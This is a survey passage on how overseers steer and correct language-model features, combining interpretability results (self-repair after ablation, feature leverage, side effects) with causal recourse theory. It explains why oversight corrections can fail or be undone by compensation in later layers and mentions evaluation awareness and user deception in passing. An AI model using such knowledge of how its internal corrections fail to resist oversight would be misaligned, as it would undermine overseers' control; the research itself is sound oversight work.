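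Guo and colleagues measured the gap between the predicted and actual effects of steering with a feature. They studied four language models, each with a sparse autoencoder, on tasks such as naming a country's capital or language. For each selected feature, they fitted a probe that predicts the model's score for the right answer from the feature's activity. The probe's slope implies how much the score should change when someone steers with the feature. They compared this slope with the gradient, which gives the effect of a very small change in the feature. The median gradient was only 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the slope, depending on the model. When they steered by small amounts, the real effects matched the gradients almost exactly.

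Guo and colleagues also removed features one at a time. When removing a feature had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the direction in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the probe because it read only the last token. It therefore predicted no effect for features active only at earlier tokens, and they counted each such prediction as wrong.

In one case, picked afterwards as an illustration, an overseer who trusted the ranking of features would have corrected the wrong one. A model completing "In Turkey, people commonly speak" gave the word "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the feature ranked first for the task barely changed this probability. Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the first edit was four times larger.

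More observations of the same sort would not necessarily close the gap. Ordinary prompts move a model's activations in only some directions, and an edit may move them in a direction that none of the prompts do. Guo and colleagues prove that two models could then behave identically on every observed prompt and still respond differently to the edit. Recourse researchers face a similar limit and need causal assumptions to get past it, whereas an overseer with white-box access can compute a gradient. An auditor who can only read activations is closer to the recourse researcher's position.

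Gradients have limits too, because they describe the effects of small changes. When Guo and colleagues steered at five times a feature's highest observed activity, most effects differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half the predicted size. An overseer who plans a strong intervention still has to try it at full strength to know its effect.

In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) found the same division between detecting and controlling with features built for a chosen concept. For grammatical gender in English, for example, they compared a sentence containing "she" with the same sentence containing "he". One method averages the differences in activations between such pairs. Another averages the differences in gradients, which describe how the activations would have to change to make one pronoun more likely than the other.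 Across 15 tasks and ten models, activation-based methods were best at detecting the concept, and gradient-based methods were best at changing the output. With a well-chosen layer, directions from gradients had about twice the effect of directions from activations, although both methods changed the activations.

Sparse autoencoder features had the weakest effects in this comparison. Strengthening or weakening them changed the probability of the target word by an average of 5.0 percentage points. Part of the reason may be that researchers look for the features too late in the text. The difference between "she" and "he" appears in the activations only once the pronoun is there, but an intervention has to act before that. Choosing features from earlier activations raised the average to 7.5 percentage points, still far below the gradient methods.

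Drechsel and Herbold accepted an intervention only if the model kept at least 99% of its original score on ordinary text. This makes one change depend on the value of something else, as when a patient's blood pressure must be under control before surgery. Their measure covers a single word, so it doesn't show whether the effect would last through a long answer.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

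These comparisons show that many detectable features have little leverage, but they don't say what gives a feature leverage. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, derive an answer from the way a language model chooses its next token. The model gives every possible token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising all the scores equally changes no probability. To make a concept more likely, an intervention has to raise the scores of the tokens that express it by more than the average, where the average counts likely tokens more heavily. For a small intervention, the result is

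change in the concept's probability ≈ σₚ(Jv) × σₚ(r) × Corrₚ(r, Jv).

In words, the effect is capacity times responsiveness times alignment. The overseer adds the vector v to the activations. J is a matrix of gradients that converts v into changes in the token scores, so Jv lists those changes. The list r has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other. σₚ is a standard deviation and Corrₚ is a correlation, both computed over tokens weighted by their current probabilities p.

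Capacity measures how much the intervention moves the scores relative to one another, in any direction. Responsiveness depends only on q, the current total probability of the concept's tokens. It equals √(q(1 − q)), which is 0.5 when q is 50% and about 0.1 when q is 1% or 99%. Alignment measures whether the scores that rise belong to the right tokens.

An invented example shows how an intervention can backfire. Suppose a model is about to name a colour, with probabilities of 0.2 for green, 0.7 for blue and 0.1 for red. An overseer adds a "green" vector that raises the score of green by 1 unit but unintentionally raises the score of blue by 2. The average rise is 0.2 × 1 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.6, so green rises by 0.6 less than the average. Capacity is 0.66, responsiveness 0.4 and alignment −0.45, and their product is −0.12. If the overseer adds the vector at a tenth of its strength, the probability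 of green falls from 20% to about 18.8%, even though its score rises.

Shafran and Geva tested the decomposition on 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations, in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. For each concept, they generated texts that express it and neutral texts that don't, and derived directions from the difference between the two groups. They used the words that appeared only in the first group as r.

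Capacity was scarce. These models' activation vectors have thousands of dimensions, but the output was sensitive to the equivalent of only 23 to 47 directions, around 1% of the total, and these varied with the context. The directions that linear probes found had 38% more capacity than random ones, a modest advantage given that these directions detect a concept well.

In the experiments on responsiveness, the context limited what steering could do. As long as the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5%. Steering in random directions produced the same pattern. An overseer can therefore push a model towards tokens that are already likely far more easily than towards ones the context makes unlikely. In Karimi and colleagues' terms, the action depends on the current values of other variables, as a credit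 application depends on a visa.

Alignment also varied with the context. Shafran and Geva computed the best direction for promoting a concept in one text and tried it in another. There it had at most 40% of the alignment of the second text's own best direction, and less than 10% in early layers. Where the intervention is made also matters within a single prompt. One prompt described a blue box and a green box, then asked for the colour of the blue one. The final token had more than three times the capacity of earlier tokens, but the "green" direction had an alignment of only 0.14 there, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Steering at "green" had 3.2 times as much effect on the answer as steering at the final token.

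To see whether all three factors are necessary, they steered in 16,000 passages of web text and sorted the results by whether each factor was in its top or bottom quarter. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept suppressed that concept. When all three were low, steering had practically no effect.

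They then used the result to build causal probes, which are linear probes restricted to high-capacity directions. The restriction keeps training from selecting a direction that is informative but inert. On a score combining concept expression and fluency, causal probes steered better than ordinary probes by a median of 118% on Gemma, 57% on Qwen, 23% on Mistral and 17% on Llama. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The gain is large because ordinary probes steer badly. Causal probes often did about as well as the much simpler method of subtracting average activations, so they are more useful for explaining what was wrong with ordinary probes than for improving on the best available steering.

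The findings suggest that a feature's leverage varies with the input. A vector that corrects a fault in one conversation may do nothing in another, or make the fault worse, so an overseer would have to test it on the kinds of input where the fault occurs. It is less clear how far this applies to the faults that worry auditors most, because Shafran and Geva count a concept as expressed when certain words become more likely. This measure can detect refusal but may miss deception of a user, which may not make any particular words more likely. A feature can also have leverage over what a model says but little over what it does, as with most of the vectors in Anthropic's tests of evaluation awareness.

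### Knowledge that a model has but does not use

An overseer may try to correct a feature that is already working properly. For example, a model can accept a false statement about Indonesian customs even when it knows enough about Indonesia to reject it. Arif and colleagues tested Llama and Gemma on cases where the model gave the right advice if the prompt named the country and made no false statement. With the false statement added, Llama still gave the right advice in only 25.5% of these cases and Gemma in 17.6%. When the researchers blocked the models from attending to the false statement while they answered, the figures rose to 88.9% and 85.7%, so the statement had been overriding knowledge the models already had.

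The place to intervene was therefore the route by which the statement reached the answer, and this route was fairly narrow. Blocking it in four of Llama's 32 layers brought the figure to 66.0%, and blocking it in six of Gemma's 48 layers brought it to 73.2%.

The training results supported the same diagnosis. Arif and colleagues trained the models on good answers about each country, which improved their advice when the prompt contained no false statement but made them more likely to accept a false statement when it did. Llama's rate of resisting false statements fell from 17% to 6%. When the training also included false statements with corrected answers, the rate rose to 85%, and the improvement held for countries that were not in the training data. However, all three models also became somewhat less willing to believe true statements. An overseer who had found and strengthened the models'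 knowledge of customs would have acted on a real feature but probably made the fault worse.

### Practitioners with a steering tool

There is little evidence on whether people can find the right feature in practice. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine learning researchers and engineers as they debugged CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Seven had never used steering. A sparse autoencoder split CLIP's internal representation of an image into components, and a web tool ranked these by their estimated influence on the prediction. The participants first worked with the ranking alone, then received sliders that could reduce a component to zero or double it.

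All eight participants corrected two faults. In the first, words written across a picture determined how the model identified it. In the second, replacing a man with a woman shifted the predicted job towards one of lower status. Participants needed an average of 2.1 attempts to correct the first fault and 1.5 to correct the second. Seven of them did so at least partly by suppressing components they suspected. Two strengthened components for the right answer, which can make the model produce that answer, such as "banana", without making it any less sensitive to writing.

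One participant fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without noticing what the fault was or which component caused it. Labarta and colleagues take this as a sign that steering helps people explore. It also suggests that a corrected output is poor evidence of a correct diagnosis, particularly when the person can keep moving sliders until the answer changes.

After using the sliders, six participants said they based their trust on how the model responded, whereas some had earlier relied on how plausible the explanation seemed. Five pointed out, unprompted, that their tests did not fully establish cause and effect. Only one understood that the slider multiplied a component's activity. Several of the others thought they were adjusting the model's weights, which would have made the change permanent.

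The study shows that people new to steering can use it to test ideas about a model, at least when a tool has already listed the likely components. It can't show how often they would succeed with harder faults, since everyone succeeded and both faults were visible in the images. It also can't separate the effect of steering from that of practice, because participants always used the sliders second. The list of components also matters, because in earlier work cited by Labarta and colleagues, only about 10–15% of sparse autoencoder features in CLIP could be steered to any meaningful degree.

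Each correction also applied to a single image. Three participants said fixing one prediction does not show that the model will do better on others, and three worried that changing one component would disturb the rest. One of these asked for an overall score so users could weigh a local repair against its effects elsewhere in the model.

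## How a change to one feature affects the others

Some of the practitioners who corrected CLIP feared disturbing its other components. Recourse research has a result about when such a fear is justified. Karimi and colleagues proved that making the changes described in a counterfactual explanation is certain to produce the state it describes only if the changed variables have no descendants, which are other variables they affect directly or indirectly.

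The proof uses a formula for where each variable ends up. Let xᵢ be the current value of variable i, δᵢ the change that the explanation calls for, and I the set of variables the person acts on. With hard interventions, the new value is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + δᵢ, if i is in I

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + fᵢ(paᵢ′) − fᵢ(paᵢ), if it is not.

Here fᵢ is the equation that produces variable i from its direct causes, and paᵢ and paᵢ′ are the values of those causes before and after the action. The second line means that a variable the action doesn't directly change will still change if its causes do. In the loan example, this line gives the extra $3,000 in savings.

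If the changed variables have no descendants, the causes of every other variable do not change. The second line then reduces to xᵢ′ = xᵢ, and the person ends up with exactly the feature values given in the explanation. Otherwise, at least one other variable generally changes too, and the model may or may not approve the result. The proof excludes rare cases in which a descendant does not respond to a particular change. Such actions therefore always work when all the features are independent, but Karimi and colleagues consider this unrealistic for the data that banks use.

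An overlooked descendant can help a person, as the savings helped the loan applicant, or it can harm them. An explanation might advise a rice grower to move to a higher field, but the temperature drops by one degree for every 100 metres of altitude, so the yield may not improve at all.

For soft interventions the formula has a single line:

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + fᵢ(paᵢ′) − fᵢ(paᵢ) + δᵢ,

where δᵢ is zero for any variable the person leaves alone.

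The result concerns only descendants that the actor does not change directly, so one solution is to act on them as well. An applicant would have to hold savings constant while earning more, which takes effort and gives up the helpful rise in savings. An overseer needs only one more patch to hold a second feature at its old value. Karimi and colleagues proved their result for applicants, but the mathematics applies to any system that such equations describe, including a network's raw activations and, less certainly, the features that interpreters construct.

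### An invented example: flattery and restraint

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a language model has two internal features. Feature A pushes the model towards flattering the user. Feature B restrains flattery, and A triggers it:

B = 0.5A + 0.5.

The model flatters the user whenever the score A − 1.6B is above −1. On the current prompt A is 4, so B is 2.5 and the score is 4 − 1.6 × 2.5 = 0. This is above −1, so the model flatters the user.

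An overseer decides to weaken A and calculates how far to go, assuming B stays at 2.5. Cutting A to 2.5 would then give a score of 2.5 − 4 = −1.5, which seems more than enough to stop the flattery. But when the overseer runs the model, the cut to A also lowers B to 1.75. The score is 2.5 − 2.8 = −0.3, and the flattery continues. Even removing A entirely isn't enough, because B falls to 0.5 and the score is −0.8.

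Substituting the equation for B into the score gives 0.2A − 0.8. Lowering A by one unit would lower the score by 1 if B stayed fixed, but in the model it lowers the score by only 0.2, because it also removes some of B's restraint on the score.

Adding 0.7 to B works, because it raises B to 3.2 and lowers the score to 4 − 5.12 = −1.12. Changing B affects no other feature, so the calculation on paper was right. Cutting A to 2.5 while holding B at 2.5 would also work, and would give the score of −1.5 that the overseer expected.

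The choice between a soft and a hard intervention affects whether the correction holds on other prompts. If the overseer adds 0.7 to B (a soft intervention), the restraint still grows with A, and the correction holds for prompts on which A is below 4.6. If the overseer instead fixes B at 3.2 (a hard intervention), the correction fails once A reaches 4.12.

An overseer who can run the model would soon notice that weakening A had failed, but would find it harder to work out why. They might remove A, see the flattery continue, and conclude that A had nothing to do with it, even though A drives both the flattery and the restraint on it.

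### Compensation after ablation

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern in real language models. It compares two measures of how much a layer matters. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the predicted token. The total effect is how much ablating the layer changes that score after all later layers have responded. In the flattery example, A has a direct effect of 1 per unit and a total effect of 0.2.

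Researchers studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements, such as which sport a person plays. To ablate a layer, they replaced its output with the output from a different prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation might also break later layers that rely on the original output.

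Two kinds of change in later layers helped to explain this. In the researchers' examples, a later attention layer took over part of the ablated layer's work. They named this partial replacement the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Later MLP layers behaved more like the restraint in the flattery example. They lowered the predicted token's score when an attention layer supported it strongly, and lowered it less once that layer was ablated. The model had learned to compensate even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to teach redundancy.

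Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in smaller components and on ordinary text. They ablated single attention heads, which are the units that make up an attention layer, in models of several sizes and families. Their measure is

self-repair = (change in the token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect).

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the right token, and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In the flattery example, removing A changes its direct effect by −4 and the score by −0.8, so self-repair is −0.8 − (−4) = 3.2.

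Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. It sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution, so that the model predicted the right token better without the head. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of that effect had no clear relationship to what happened when the head was removed.

Some of the compensation comes from normalisation rather than from another component taking over. In this step, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before turning it into token scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30% of self-repair to this step. Much of the rest comes from a small set of MLP neurons that normally cancel earlier outputs. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

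An ablation test can therefore make an important component look unimportant. Self-repair may also weaken a correction, because later layers could restore some of what an overseer removes. This second point is an inference, since both studies measured how well models predict tokens, not whether they resume a harmful behaviour. The 7-billion-parameter model is also small by current standards.

### Independence and causal separability

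In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) examine the idea that models internally represent concepts as directions. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays the same. Language and gender are separable, for example, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover every combination of English or French with male or female. Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian are not separable, because a word can't undergo both.

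They prove that, under certain conditions, steering towards one concept leaves separable concepts alone. In their notation, a model represents the text so far as a vector λ and each possible next word y as a vector γ(y). The word's score is λᵀγ(y), and the difference between two words' scores determines the odds between them. Adding a steering vector v to λ changes the difference between "queen" and "king" by

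vᵀ[γ(queen) − γ(king)].

If v represents the switch from English to French as Park and colleagues define it, this product is zero. The odds of "queen" against "king" therefore stay the same, while the odds of "roi" against "king" rise.

Separable concepts should be at right angles, or orthogonal, but ordinary angles aren't a reliable test of separability. Stretching the space of λ and making an opposite adjustment to the space of γ changes the angles between concepts without changing any of the model's outputs. Park and colleagues therefore define a "causal inner product", which measures angles so that separable concepts are orthogonal. They estimate it from how the word vectors vary across the vocabulary, assuming, for example, that whether a random word is French gives little information about whether it refers to a man or a woman.

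Causal separability is a weaker condition than the independence that recourse requires. It requires only that variables can occur in any combination, whereas Karimi and colleagues' result depends on whether one variable affects another. Salary and savings are separable because people can have any combination of the two, but a raise still adds to savings. Flattery and restraint are also separable, but changing one can still affect the other.

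The theorem still holds because its proof covers only the last layer, just before the model computes its word scores, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. No later layer can respond to a change there, so in recourse terms those features have no descendants. Overseers often steer in the middle of a network, where many layers follow. Lee and colleagues warn against using the theorem to justify claims about middle layers.

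Park and colleagues found that the directions for separable concepts in a language model were nearly orthogonal. But random directions are also nearly orthogonal in a space with thousands of dimensions, so this is weak evidence that the model represents the concepts separately. Some concepts also aren't single directions. For example, some models represent the days of the week as a circle.

Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, tried to avoid the problem of random directions by studying the exceptions to orthogonality. They used a stricter definition of separability, under which intervening on one concept must not affect the other. In three models, they measured the 28 pairwise contrasts among eight languages. Most contrasts with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions tended to involve related languages, which would be surprising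 if the geometry were accidental.

This overlap could matter for safety, because a filter or steering vector built for one language may also affect related languages. Marinov and colleagues did not demonstrate this in practice. When they added language directions to the activations, word probabilities shifted, but the effect on generated text was limited.

### When directions overlap

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, object that complete separation is impossible once a model has more concepts than dimensions. A space with d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to one another. For example, three concepts that vary independently can be kept separate in three dimensions, but on a flat page at least two of them must overlap.

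Three lines on a flat page overlap least when they are 60 degrees apart. Moving one unit along any of them then changes the reading on each of the others by half a unit, up or down. With thousands of dimensions, a model can fit in many more directions with much smaller overlaps. A model with more features than dimensions still can't isolate them all perfectly, but the remaining overlap may be too small to matter.

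Gao and colleagues tested steering with 100 concepts on two models. For each test prompt, they found the direction from the model's ordinary representation to one that expressed the concept, then split the steering vector into parts parallel and perpendicular to that direction. When they reduced the perpendicular part, the concept took more steering to appear, but the output stayed coherent for longer. Prompts with similar directions did not respond more alike (correlation −0.034). Gao and colleagues conclude that overlap between concepts makes the result for a single prompt unpredictable. Their data fit this, but they can't observe the underlying concepts directly, and differences in how responsive each context is could also contribute.

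If a steering vector for A also points partly along B, this overlap means that the overseer changes both features from the start. In the flattery example, the overseer changed only A, and the model then changed B. Similarly, in recourse, one action can change several features at once, which Karimi and colleagues call a "fat-hand" intervention. For example, moving to a better-paid job changes both an applicant's income and length of employment.

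A vector can also overlap with other features because of the examples used to build it. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that even when a concept has its own direction, the direction researchers recover may include other things that occur with it in the examples. Anthropic had the same concern about its evaluation-awareness vectors. Collecting more examples of the same kind may not help. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains that if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, a method can't recover a feature for either one alone.

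Another response is to reduce the overlap. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, connect the two literatures more directly than most, since Schölkopf also co-wrote the paper with Karimi and colleagues' proof. They compare an ideal intervention, which changes one feature and nothing else, with what the model actually does. If each feature has a direction of length one, adding δ to feature j changes the reading on feature k by

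δ × (f_k · f_j),

where f_k and f_j are the two directions. In a simplified linear model, they prove an upper limit on the average gap between the ideal and the actual output. One part of the limit is there without any intervention. The other part grows with δ² and with the average squared overlap among features, so strong interventions on overlapping features have the most room to go wrong.

They tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They took a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, retrained it with a penalty for overlap, and inserted it halfway through the network. They then trained the rest of the model to work with it. On arithmetic word problems, they turned off the feature for the first name in the problem and inserted the feature for another name. Across 3,960 such cases, the model used the new name 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% with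 no penalty. The penalty did not make the model worse at arithmetic.

The improvement in isolation was smaller. Isolation was measured by how far the swap changed which features the model used, so lower scores are better. The score was 0.214 with the strongest penalty and 0.222 with no penalty, while the two weaker penalties gave worse scores than no penalty. Miller and colleagues also point out that a person's name has no effect on the answer to an arithmetic problem. In recourse terms, the answer is not a descendant of the name, so the arithmetic was likely to stay correct. Changing a feature that the rest of the answer depends on would be a harder test.

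Checking only the feature one meant to change can also miss damage. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tests a method that switches a concept to a new value and is meant to keep everything else about a sample the same. The experiment gradually made the concept more dependent on the rest of the sample. A classifier detected the new value every time, but the error relative to the correct result rose from 0.011 to 0.206. Even the largest error was far smaller than the error from leaving the sample unchanged, so the method still helped.

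### Predicting side effects in advance

Before steering a model, an overseer choosing among hundreds of features would like to know which ones will cause side effects. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tests whether statistics that take little compute can predict this. The study covers 300 sparse autoencoder features in each of four models: GPT-2-small, Pythia-70M, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B.

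For each feature, Duan added its direction at the last token of many passages and measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently the change in the token scores points the same way across passages. Collateral spread is the number of later features that change by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the effect on the output. Without the division, a feature could have a low collateral spread merely because it does very little.

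An approximation suggests why prediction might work. If steering adds αd to the activations, a later feature changes by roughly

α × (gradient of the later feature)ᵀ d.

A direction d that points partly along many such gradients will disturb many later features. Duan therefore recorded how closely each feature's direction lines up with those of other features. Duan also recorded which features tend to be active at the same time and how strongly each feature's direction affects the token scores by itself.

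Together, these statistics ranked features by their side effects much better than chance, and better than rankings based only on how often or how strongly each feature is active. For the number of later features disturbed, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0.38 to 0.63, depending on the model. Side effects were hardest to predict in Gemma.

Duan then used the predictions to pick features that had been left out of the fitting, and steered with them on new text. The table compares the features with the best and worst predictions. Higher stability and lower collateral spread are better, and values are comparable only within a row.

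| Model | Stability: predicted clean / predicted messy | Collateral spread: predicted clean / predicted messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 / 0.538 | 3.49 / 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803 | 0.68 / 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 / 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 / 0.281 |

The predictions helped with both collateral spread and stability only in GPT-2-small, and the effect on collateral spread there was not statistically significant after the strictest correction. In Llama, the largest model, the features with better predictions had about a quarter less collateral spread but were no more stable.

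Crowding was the most useful statistic in GPT-2-small, but in Llama the direct effect on token scores was the best guide to collateral spread. When Duan replaced Llama's sparse autoencoder with one that had four times as many features, the benefit became less reliable and appeared in stability instead of collateral spread. The model was the same, so part of what an overseer measures as a side effect depends on the autoencoder used to define the features.

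The screening is still useful for deciding which features to test first, provided the overseer refits the predictions for each model and autoencoder. Collateral spread counts every later feature that moves, including any that have to move for the correction to work. In the flattery example, an overseer who strengthens B wants later features that produce praise to weaken, but that weakening would count as collateral spread.

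### Corrections that ought to spread

Sometimes a correction is incomplete unless other things change with it. Suppose a developer edits a model's weights so that it places a company in Turin instead of Lyon. The model should then place the company in Italy, but it shouldn't name a different founder. Researchers who edit facts in models call the changes that should follow from an edit ripple effects. Duan uses the same term for unwanted changes to other knowledge or behaviour. A developer has to check for missing changes as well as unwanted ones, since the same edit can produce both.

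An experiment with temporary interventions suggests that one change can alter several related facts. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, worked with groups of features instead of single ones. They ran Gemma 2 2B on simple questions and linked features in neighbouring layers whose activity had a correlation above 0.9. They then discarded features that are active in many kinds of text, and the remaining groups seemed to represent a country, a word or a relation such as "capital city".

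They then turned off the group for the country in the question and strengthened the group for another country. When asked for the language of China with the Nigeria group strengthened, the model answered "English". Across ten countries, such swaps produced the other country's capital in 98% of cases, its currency in 93% and its language in 96%. The method worked less well on translation, where it succeeded in 75% of cases, and on tasks such as giving a verb's past tense, where it succeeded in 48%.

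Deng and colleagues acted on features in many layers at once, so they set many of the descendants themselves instead of letting one change pass to them. In that respect the experiment resembles the case where the overseer cuts A and also holds B in place. Also, the links between features are correlations, so they don't show that one feature in a group causes the next. But the results suggest that an overseer who wants a correction to reach several related facts may do better to change a group of features than a single one. Turning off a group often left performance on other tasks intact.

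Concept bottleneck models are designed so that people can correct them. Such a model first scores a list of named concepts, then bases its decision on those scores alone. A doctor who sees that the model has misjudged the swelling in a scan can replace the score for "swelling", and the model recalculates its decision. In the basic version, the scores for other concepts stay the same, even if the same mistake probably affected them too.

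Stochastic versions also learn how the concepts vary together, and use this to adjust the remaining scores. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, correcting concept A changes the expected score of concept B by

(covariance of A and B ÷ variance of A) × correction to A.

Suppose the covariance between the swelling and inflammation scores is 2, and the variance of the swelling score is 4. If a doctor raises the swelling score by 3, the expected inflammation score rises by 1.5 without the doctor changing it directly.

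Correcting the estimate of one feature can change the estimates of both its causes and its effects, whereas an action on the feature changes only its effects. If a bank discovers that it underestimated an applicant's savings, it has some reason to think it underestimated the salary too, but a deposit into the savings account doesn't raise the salary. A model that corrects a concept it misread in a patient should therefore update both causes and effects, while a model that predicts the result of a treatment should update only the effects, which requires it to represent the direction of causation. Causal versions of the design add a graph of the concepts for this purpose.

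Ordinary language models have no such list of concepts between the input and the answer. An overseer who corrects one internal feature therefore can't assume that the others will change to match, and has to find out which of them change.

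## Choosing an intervention when the causal structure is uncertain

An overseer can run the model to learn what a change does, but an applicant has to choose an action before seeing its effects. The choice was easy in the loan example because the equation for savings was given. A real bank would have to estimate that equation from data. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proved that if an action affects any other variable, no amount or type of data can, in general, guarantee that the action will change the decision. Such a guarantee requires knowing the true structural equations.

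To see why, suppose that half of all employees get a raise, and that a randomised trial of a training course finds the same proportion among those who took it and those who did not. Perhaps the course does nothing. Or perhaps it reverses everyone's fortunes, so that people who would have got a raise without it miss out, and the others get one. With U as a fair coin toss, T = 1 for taking the course and R = 1 for a raise, the two possibilities are:

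Model A: R := U

Model B: R := U if T = 0, and R := 1 − U if T = 1

Both models predict raises for half of each group, so no survey or trial can distinguish them. But they disagree about an applicant who skipped the course and got no raise. Abduction gives U = 0 in both models, from which model A predicts that the course would have made no difference and model B predicts that it would have brought a raise. Deciding between them would require observing the same person at the same moment both with and without the course.

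The counterexample in the proof has three variables and relies on the same kind of symmetry. Karimi and colleagues add that even the true equations may not be enough, because abduction sometimes only narrows a noise term to a range of values.

### Actions that will probably work

Since certainty is impossible, they propose two methods for finding actions that are likely to succeed. Both require the causal graph, which shows which variables directly affect which, and both assume that there are no hidden common causes. The graph is much easier to know than the equations. For example, most people would agree that salary affects savings, but few could say by how much.

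One method averages over possible equations. It assumes that each variable equals some unknown function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, and uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Functions that fit the data well get more weight. For each action, the method then produces a range of outcomes for this particular applicant instead of a single prediction, and the search becomes

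minimise cost(a) subject to E[h(a)] − γ × SD[h(a)] ≥ 0.5.

An action a passes if E[h(a)] − γ SD[h(a)] is at least 0.5, the score at which the bank approves. h(a) is the bank's score after the action, E and SD are the average and standard deviation of that score over the possible outcomes, and a larger γ makes the recommendation more cautious. With γ = 2, an action with an average score of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.05 passes, because 0.62 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.52. An action with a higher average of 0.70 but a standard deviation of 0.15 fails, because 0.70 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.40.

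The constraint limits the chance of refusal but does not rule it out. If the estimated distribution is correct, Cantelli's inequality puts that chance at no more than 1/(1 + γ²), which is one in five when γ = 2. When γ = 0, there is no useful limit, because a few very high scores can lift the average above 0.5 even when most outcomes are refusals.

The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. An action can change only its descendants, so the method holds everything else at the applicant's own values and estimates the average effect among people who share them. It omits the step that recovered the loan applicant's unexplained $2,500 in savings. If people save 30% of their salary on average, the average score at salary s is s + 5 × 0.3s = 2.5s, which reaches $225,000 at a salary of $90,000. Even without a safety margin, the method would therefore recommend a raise of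 $15,000 when $10,000 would be enough. Someone with $2,500 less than average in savings would score only $212,500 at a salary of $90,000, and the bank would refuse the loan again.

The best method for an applicant depends partly on what the noise represents. The individual prediction makes sense if the noise is mostly lasting traits, such as thrift, while the average is more appropriate if it reflects circumstances that may change before the next application.

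Karimi and colleagues tested both methods on data generated from equations they wrote, so they could check whether each recommendation would have worked. The table gives the percentage that did. The last column is for a seven-variable model of loan applicants with a linear classifier.

| Method | Linear equations | Curved equations | Noise that does not simply add | Loan model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
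| Fit one set of linear equations | 100 | 54 | 98 | 19 |
| Fit one set of flexible equations | 90 | 91 | 70 | 41 |
| Average over equations | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Average effect among similar people | 89 | 98 | 100 | 94 |

Relying on a single set of equations could fail badly, though it succeeded 80% to 94% of the time with two other classifiers on the same loan model. The more cautious methods required applicants to make larger changes. In the last column, someone who knew the true equations could have succeeded with an average change of 15.8, measured relative to the range of each feature. Averaging over equations raised this to 18.0, and using similar people raised it to 23.7. Every method had the correct graph, so the experiments don't show how much a mistaken graph would worsen the results.

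Predicting an intervention's effects from correlations between features, without the causal graph, can give wrong answers. Suppose that education raises income, and that both raise savings. An applicant earns a degree and also receives a large gift. A method based on correlations would look at people with the same education and savings, find that they tend to have high incomes, and overestimate the applicant's income, because the gift raises savings without raising income. The graph shows that income should be predicted from education alone. An overseer could make the same mistake with internal features that are often active together.

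### Testing a graph of concepts

The weights give the overseer the true equations for a model's raw activations, while the bank has no such equations for its applicants. But the weights don't show which concepts affect which others. People can infer from common sense that salary probably affects savings, but not whether a model's recognition of danger leads to refusal directly or through another concept.

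Causal abstraction is a way to test a proposed graph. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory and includes a small network built by hand to carry out a known algorithm. Inspecting the network's weights does not reveal whether it carries out the algorithm. The two are connected because they respond to interventions in the same way.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then adds c. The test runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and separately on 4, 5, 7. It copies the activations that supposedly hold S from the second run into the first. In the proposed algorithm, S is now 9 and c is still 3, so the network should answer 12. If those activations actually held b + c, the answer would be 1 + 12 = 13. In general, for a base input x and a source input x′, the test checks whether

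N(x, h_S ← h_S(x′)) = A(x, S ← S(x′)),

where N is the network, A is the algorithm and h_S is the part of the activations matched with S. The proportion of input pairs that pass is the interchange intervention accuracy.

Concepts rarely correspond to single neurons, so researchers first look for an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into new coordinates. Most studies use only linear maps. Researchers then swap some of the coordinates and convert the result back into activations.

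### Graphs that pass too easily

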